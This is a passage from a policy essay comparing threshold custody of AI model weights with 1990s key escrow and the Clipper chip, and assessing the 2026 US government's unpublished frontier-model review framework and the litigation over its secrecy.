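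The First Amendment restrains governments, not private agreements, so a developer that voluntarily lets custodians veto a release has no First Amendment claim against them. A law that required the custodians' consent before anyone could publish weights would be much more vulnerable to challenge, since it would amount to a licensing system run by the custodians. The published export rules exempt software that its owner has already made widely available, but that exemption would not cover weights in custody, which are unpublished.

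### Foreign custodians under such an order

Suppose a 3-of-5 scheme has two American custodians and three foreign ones, and a letter like the June one arrives. Whether the foreign custodians may continue depends on what they hold.

A custodian with a readable copy of the weights would need a licence, but US export rules generally do not count sending strongly encrypted data abroad as an export, as long as the sender keeps it out of certain countries. The same rules treat handing over a decryption key much like handing over the data, if the sender knows the key will release the data. One share of a divided key releases nothing by itself, so a foreigner who holds one share and uses it only to approve decryption in the United States may never receive controlled technology.

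Custodians might win with that argument in court months later, but they would probably not rely on it on the first evening. Anthropic cut off its American users, whom the order did not cover, because it had 90 minutes and faced criminal penalties. Custodians in the same position would probably suspend every foreign member. The two remaining Americans could not meet the threshold of three, so nobody could unlock the file until Commerce granted a licence or withdrew the letter.

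Appointing three Americans would prevent this lockout, but they would be enough to meet the threshold, so the US government could order them to open the file or to refuse. An "owner and custodian" rule with a single foreign custodian is even more fragile, because suspending that one institution would lock the owner out. Custodians could ask in advance for an exemption like the one Anthropic's foreign staff received on 26 June, but Commerce would then decide who could serve, making the custodians somewhat less independent.

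### Several countries and one data centre

To open a file held under a *k*-of-*n* scheme, a government must control *k* custodians. To keep it shut, the government must control *n* − *k* + 1, so that fewer than *k* remain available. These numbers add up to *n* + 1, so for a given *n*, raising *k* makes the file harder to force open but easier to keep shut.

| Rule | Custodians needed to open the file | Custodians needed to keep it shut |
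|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3-of-5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4-of-5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

If the five custodians of a 3-of-5 scheme are in five countries, three governments would have to cooperate to open the file. This is the main argument for spreading custodians around the world. Apple's experience gives this argument some support, because Britain dropped its worldwide demand after another government objected. A quorum of states, like the one proposed for the rules built into AI chips, would formalise that sort of resistance.

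The custodians would have to be separate institutions, however, not foreign branches of one company. American courts can order a company to produce what it controls abroad, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 made this explicit for customers' data held by communications providers. Close allies may also enforce each other's orders, and custodians in countries that routinely do so should count as being in one country. Each extra country also brings another government that could seize a share or order its custodian to block a release that everyone else wants.

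The strongest reply to all this is that models run in data centres, and the government of the territory where they run can act without the custodians. This seems right for an order to withhold a model. Anthropic switched off both models within hours, and foreign custodians could not have kept them on. Custodians abroad could restore service only if they had their own copy of the weights and enough computing power to run it. The developer would have good reason to fear that arrangement, because it would create a second way to access the weights.

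Using foreign custodians only partly protects the weights against an order to decrypt them. While a model is running, its weights are decrypted in the machines' memory, and a government could order the operator to copy them. A secure enclave would stop an ordinary operator from doing this, but the enclave relies on software that the chip's maker has signed. The government could therefore order the maker to sign a version that releases the weights. The FBI made a similar demand of Apple, but that case ended early, so it is still unknown whether an American court could compel this kind of help. If a domestic chip maker complied, having five foreign custodians would not protect the weights.

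A government might also want to use a model more freely than its owner allows, without taking a copy. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused contract terms permitting "any lawful purpose" because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The government took its business elsewhere and did not force Anthropic to serve it. If a government did try to force a company to serve it, custodians who only guarded a stored file would have no say. Custodians who had to approve each program the enclave ran could refuse, though the chip maker could be ordered to bypass them.

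Custodians in several countries give real protection to a stored model file when no readable copy exists anywhere and the model is not running. A new model awaiting a release decision could be kept this way if its developer were willing to leave it unused. The protection is much weaker for a model in daily use. Even for a stored file, a determined government could order the developer to train an equivalent model, since the company would still have its data, code and staff.

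### Orders of secrecy

Governments can hide an order to give access more easily than an order to withhold it. Apple's British customers could see that a feature had gone, even though Apple could not tell them why, and Anthropic's customers lost both models on a Friday evening. The Commerce Department had sent its letter privately, but Anthropic announced it the same day. Copying the weights would not interrupt anyone's service, so the public might never learn of it.

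A gag order works as long as everyone who knows about the demand is within the government's reach. If any three of five custodians can open the file and three of them are in one country, a court there could order those three to open it and say nothing, and the other two would have no reason to suspect it. If only two were there, the government would have to approach somebody abroad, who could refuse and tell the press. A foreign custodian with staff or property in the country might still keep quiet to protect them.

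Notifying every custodian of every request would make secrecy harder, because a foreign custodian would learn of the order even when its approval was not needed. A court could forbid the domestic custodians to send the notification, so this protection works only if the equipment cannot open the file without sending it. Britain took almost two years to admit to its first notice, and only because a tribunal forced it to. If custodians had to wait that long to learn that a government had copied a set of weights, they could do nothing to get the copy back.

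## Why key escrow lost support, and what that asks of weight custody

Governments can compel custodians only once a custody scheme exists, and key escrow never came into general use. The people involved still disagree about why. If it failed because of a technical flaw, supporters of weight custody mainly need better engineering, but if it failed because companies and the public refused it, good engineering will not be enough.

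### The opposition of 1993 and 1994

Escrow was unpopular from the start. NIST invited public comment in July 1993, and Kehl and colleagues report that only two of the 320 comments received were favourable. Many experts did not trust the government to hold the keys. Companies disliked an expensive chip that only one supplier made, and some suspected that a ban on other kinds of encryption would follow. Even AT&T, which was selling the Clipper telephone, belonged to a group of 26 large computer companies that criticised the plan's economics.

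In January 1994, more than three dozen cryptographers, security experts and privacy advocates wrote to the Clinton administration asking it to drop the Clipper scheme, but the administration adopted it as a federal standard the next month. An electronic petition against Clipper collected more than 50,000 signatures, an unprecedented number at the time. By March, 80% of Americans opposed Clipper in a CNN/Time poll, although most of them probably knew little about the chip before they were polled.

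The administration responded with a publicity campaign instead of dropping the scheme. Unpopularity made escrow harder to promote, but it can't fully explain why escrow lost support.

### What the flaw ended

Kehl and colleagues call the weakness that Blaze found in Clipper's checksum the "final death blow" to the chip. In their account, officials kept pursuing other forms of escrow for several more years.

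Blaze thinks his discovery may have hastened the end of key escrow, but that escrow would probably have failed even with a sound checksum. A growing database of everybody's keys would have been very attractive to eavesdroppers. Clipper also needed a special chip, while by the 1990s a manufacturer could often add encryption in software for almost nothing per copy. He argues that the market would never have accepted the extra cost, even if people had trusted the scheme.

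The argument about cost is convincing for Clipper, but it does not explain why the later versions failed, since the 1995 proposal allowed escrow in software. The danger of a key database applied to every version.

### What the participants remembered

Jarvis and Martin tried to settle the question by interviewing people involved at the time. They requested 55 interviews between October 2020 and March 2021 and list eleven interviewees. Four had been government officials: Stewart Baker and Richard George of the NSA, Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, and William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department. The others included Denning, two people from the software industry and several privacy advocates. Jarvis and Martin asked everyone the same questions, including an open one about what had decided the matter.

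The interviews covered four possible causes.

| Possible cause | Why it might have ended escrow | What participants said |
|---|---|---|
| Public knowledge of cryptography | Free programs such as PGP offered an alternative, and outside experts could criticise the design | Denning thought PGP had no impact, because it was too hard for most people to use |
| Court cases | Some judges found that the export rules violated freedom of speech | McConnell said briefings never treated the cases as important; George called them the main driver |
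| Deadlock in Congress | Lawmakers proposed bills for and against escrow, and none passed | They gave it little weight |
| Industry's fear of losing foreign sales | Customers abroad could buy encryption without escrow from somebody else | Most thought it was the biggest factor |

Jarvis and Martin conclude that industry's fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. A trade association had counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market in 1993, compared with 133 American ones. Foreign governments could have helped by adopting escrow themselves, but in 1997 the OECD declined to endorse it and the European Commission rejected it. McConnell recalled that by the end of that year, people in government felt it was pointless to keep holding back American companies. Reinsch said everybody understood that escrow "wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work".

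Eleven people is a small sample, and they were remembering events from about 25 years earlier. None of them was on the staff of the FBI, escrow's most determined supporter. Jarvis and Martin acknowledge that secrecy rules may bind former officials, and that anyone might defend their own record. The two industry interviewees had lobbied against escrow, so they had reason to think the lobbying worked. McConnell and Reinsch are better witnesses on this point, though officials may also find it easier to blame companies than a bad policy.

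The dates support the main conclusion, since the flaw became public in 1994 and the administration was still promoting escrow in 1997. George was the only interviewee who doubted industry's influence. He worked on protecting information at the NSA and may not have seen much of the lobbying.

The forecast that companies would lose sales was untested. Baker said that "nobody looked too closely" at it, and that the NSA was in no position to dispute it because nobody relied on the agency for market research. The forecast still seems to have defeated the policy, which itself relied heavily on untested predictions about crime.

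The commercial explanation also depends on distrust. Foreign customers were expected to refuse escrowed products because they did not want the American government to have access to their keys. Baker thought privacy groups could not have won alone but were formidable together with Silicon Valley. According to Jarvis and Martin, the privacy group that coordinated the 1997 report by Abelson and colleagues also received funding from industry. Jim Dempsey, an official at the group, recalled that the report stopped the government from saying "we know what we're doing. Trust us."

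Congress had meanwhile asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, for an independent study. Its 1996 report concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law prevent Americans from making, selling or using any form of encryption, and that the government gradually relax export controls without abolishing them. Marc Rotenberg, a privacy advocate, told Jarvis and Martin that the report was very influential because people in Washington saw it as authoritative and independent.

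Advocates of weight custody should expect a similar argument about foreign competition. A developer that needs outside consent will worry about rivals that don't, including Chinese companies that publish their weights. But the developer would mainly lose time, because a model that custodians have approved works the same as any other. Escrow changed the product itself, making a telephone less private for as long as its owner used it.

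### Secrecy that hid nothing

Clipper used a good cipher, Skipjack. A panel of five outside experts examined it in 1993, estimated how long it would resist a search of every key, and found no significant risk that a faster attack would break it. Their report reassured few people, because the public could not see the cipher or repeat the panel's work, and the panel's best-known member, Denning, was also escrow's best-known defender.

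The NSA published Skipjack in 1998, too late to help Clipper, which the government had already abandoned. Researchers soon found a shortcut for breaking a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds of scrambling, but not for the full cipher. The panel's judgement has held up well.

Another NSA secret caused suspicion for much longer. Many websites and devices use elliptic-curve cryptography, whose security depends on the choice of an equation, called a curve. Some curves are weak. To show that nobody had picked a weak one on purpose, the designers of the American standard curves derived them from seeds, long numbers that they put through a one-way scrambling function. This prevented anyone from choosing a curve first and working backwards to its seed. But the NSA supplied the seeds for a standard adopted in 2000 without explaining where they came from. Critics pointed out that the agency could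 have tried many seeds until it found one that produced a curve with a weakness only it knew about.

In October 2026 Anthropic reported that one of its internal Claude models had worked out where the seeds came from in under half an hour. They came from an ordinary random number generator started from a computer's clock, which makes a hidden weakness much less plausible. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptographer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. People had been searching for a joke phrase because an NSA employee remembered the seeds that way.

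Skipjack was strong and the seeds were apparently innocent, but Dual EC, the random number generator that the NSA promoted in 2006, seems to have been sabotaged. Outsiders could not safely rely on the agency's assurances to tell which were sound. Each unexplained choice made the others look worse, and suspicion about the seeds grew after the 2013 news about Dual EC.

Custodians of weights will have to keep some things secret, but they should explain as much as possible from the start, as the dispute over the seeds shows. A sentence in 2000 about how the seeds were made, with a way to check it, could have prevented a 26-year argument. By the time people investigated, they had only someone's memory to rely on, which turned out to be wrong.

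### What would make custody acceptable

The history supports five conditions for a custody scheme that people might accept, though it supports some of them better than others.

#### A published design

Openness is the best-supported lesson from key escrow. Custodians could publish their names, their voting rules, the standard for approving a release and the software that checks their approvals, while keeping dangerous test questions and security details private. They should also say what they are withholding and why. The National Research Council separated public from secret material in a similar way in 1996. Most of its committee members had security clearances, and they concluded that the country could reasonably debate encryption policy without the classified material.

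#### A basis in statute

In 1994, while Clipper was failing, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which required telephone companies to build networks that police could tap. Kehl and colleagues describe the law as a compromise. Customers could still use their own encryption, and companies had to decrypt communications only if they had supplied the encryption and had the key. Privacy advocates also won some new protections. The law is still in force, while escrow, which no statute ever required, was gone by the end of the 1990s.

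The comparison is imperfect because the wiretap law required less of companies, and the participants in escrow did not think Congress had determined its outcome. A statute also does not improve security, as the hacking of American telephone companies showed. But a custody statute would force supporters to bargain with their opponents, and it could set the deadlines and rights of appeal that the June 2026 directive against Anthropic lacked.

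#### Custodians whom opponents also accept

Clipper's two agencies answered to the same president, so people who distrusted one had little reason to trust the other. Moving the keys to private companies did not win the critics over. Jim Bidzos ran RSA Data Security, a cryptography company that had joined the industry alliance on key recovery, but in September 1997 he wrote in the *New York Times* that the FBI's proposal was like giving the government the keys to "all of our personal and professional lives". Little had changed for him because the private agents would still have had to obey the government.

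Custodians of model weights need the trust of more than the developer and the government. People who think the developer is reckless should trust some of them, and so should people who fear the government. The arrangement for guarding the internet's root key comes close to this standard, with outside witnesses from 17 countries, though that job is much less divisive.

#### A benefit to those who are bound

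"Industry wanted export relief, not key-escrow," Denning told Jarvis and Martin. The administration offered that relief to companies that promised to develop key recovery. Bidzos recalled that some members of their alliance wanted to help and others just did not want to refuse the government. An unrelated reward can attract members to a scheme, but they have little reason to make it work, and none once they can get the reward another way.

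Joint custody benefits developers directly, because dividing the key makes the stored weights harder to steal. Persuading them to accept a veto over release would be harder. The veto might reassure foreign customers, who lost access to two Anthropic models overnight in June, but only if the American government did not hold it alone. Otherwise, joint custody would have the same trouble abroad that key escrow did.

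#### A way to end the scheme

This condition is mostly an inference. Opponents of Clipper feared that a voluntary standard would turn into a ban. Phil Zimmermann warned the Senate in 1996 that democracies sometimes elect very bad people, who would inherit any surveillance tools their predecessors had built. An expiry date would have helped with both worries.

A renewal requirement would also have forced someone to check the forecasts that encryption would block wiretaps. Blaze notes that police encountered encryption in only six of the 3,194 wiretaps in the 2010 federal report, and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. Those figures come from before phones encrypted messages by default, so they don't settle today's argument, but they would have made an escrow scheme hard to justify if it had come up for renewal in 2010.

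Ending joint custody is harder than ending escrow. When an escrow scheme closes, the agents can destroy their spare keys and the owners carry on as before. When joint custody ends, the parties have to decide what happens to the weights. If the developer gets them, the restraint disappears on the expiry date, and a developer might just wait for it. If nobody gets them, the developer loses its model. An agreement could let custody of each model lapse once open models had caught up with it, since custody would protect little after that, but the custodians would need to agree on how to measure whether open models had caught up.

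### The American framework for frontier models

The most important current arrangement in the United States began with an executive order on 2 June 2026. According to Just Security, the order has the NSA use a classified process to determine whether a new model is a "covered frontier model". The government then gets access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) explains that a separate framework is supposed to set the terms of this access, including confidentiality, protection against insiders and the choice of "trusted partners" who may use the model early.

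The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and officials went through the final version with companies on 4 August. People briefed at those meetings told Axios that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" (*Scoop*, 2026). It leaves out open models. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

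The companies take part voluntarily and the government holds no share of a key, so this is not joint custody. A source told Axios that the arrangement depends on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces" (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). But companies also know that the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter restricting two new models ten days after the June order said that it did not authorise any mandatory licensing of such models.

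Conner, of the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these steps add up to a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. His other main example is OpenAI. On 26 June, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it got approval for a wider launch in July. OpenAI's cooperation does not prove coercion, since it might have agreed anyway, but it is hard to call the arrangement fully voluntary when the government had just shown what it could do to a company without one.

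Conner accepts that the president may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. He wants Congress to grant that power, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a way for Congress to overrule a restriction.

Against the five conditions, the framework does no better than Clipper, and on openness it does worse.

| Condition | Clipper | US framework, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
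| Published design | The government published the standard and the rules for releasing keys, but not the cipher | The government has published the order, but neither the framework nor the test for coverage |
| Statutory basis | No statute for escrow; existing law covered the wiretaps | No explicit statute, according to critics |
| Custodians whom opponents accept | Two executive agencies, which critics rejected | The NSA decides which models are covered; some critics want a civilian agency |
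| Benefit to those bound | A stronger cipher that companies could export | Goodwill, and possibly early warning of the government's concerns |
| A way to end it | Voluntary, with no promise that it would stay so | Voluntary on paper; any expiry date is secret |

The complaint about custodians comes partly from Congress. Representative Lori Trahan, who is co-sponsoring a bill on frontier AI, said that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). Smaller AI companies have also objected. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. The framework does not cover open models, but a small developer planning a closed model still has to guess whether that model would be covered, while its largest rivals have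 read the rules.

The administration's other agreement with the industry is easier to join and requires less. Duball reported on 30 September, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a joint four-point commitment centred on independent audits and internal controls. Auditors could supply evidence that custodians would need, but the commitment is only morally binding and gives nobody a veto.

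By contrast, the European Commission's code for the most advanced models is public. It is also voluntary, but it sits under the EU's AI Act. A company that dislikes the code can at least argue with its wording in public.

### The reasons for confidentiality

The White House first defended its silence in August, when an official told Axios that the administration would not "broadcast" documents to everyone merely because they were unclassified. It gave legal reasons later, in response to a lawsuit from the nonprofit Protect Democracy. The group requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued on 1 September, as it recounts in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026). It also asked who was taking part and what law the framework rested on.

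On 30 October the government refused to release anything. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the letter, which covers 30 records with 60 pages between them:

- The framework itself is seven pages long. The government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing information about cyber threats, and the privacy of internal deliberations.
- Another seven pages are a draft executive order, which the government identified as its record of the legal authority. It cited the privacy of deliberations again.
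- The other 28 records tell AI companies which trusted partners may use a model before release. The government said that it had derived these names from confidential customer lists.

Some of this secrecy is reasonable. With a list of the organisations that have early access to a powerful hacking model, a foreign intelligence service would know where to look for it. If developers knew the exact tests, they could train a model to score just below the threshold, and an attacker might learn something from the tests. Officials also need to be able to discuss drafts frankly. Custodians of weights would have the same reasons to keep their security arrangements and their evidence about a model's dangers secret.

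These reasons are much weaker for the basic rules. It is hard to see how an adversary would gain from knowing who decides, how long they have, or how a company can appeal. The official's remark in August also casts doubt on the national security claim, because that exemption is for classified information. The government may, however, have classified the framework later, or classified only parts of it. A legal basis that the public cannot read is also of little use to a company that wants to know whether it may refuse.

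Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, argues for publication in ARI's *White House to Keep AI Regulatory Framework Secret* because a rulebook can restrain AI companies only if people outside them know the rules. The same is true of rules meant to restrain the government. If people outside the government can't read the limits on how officials may use a model during those 30 days, they can't notice when officials break them.

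Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests a compromise in which the detailed tests stay classified but the government publishes a simpler screen, based on computing power or ability, so that developers can tell whether their model will be reviewed. This would have been harder for Clipper, because anyone with the cipher could have built a telephone without the escrow. A developer who knows the screen can avoid review only by building a weaker model.

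As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.
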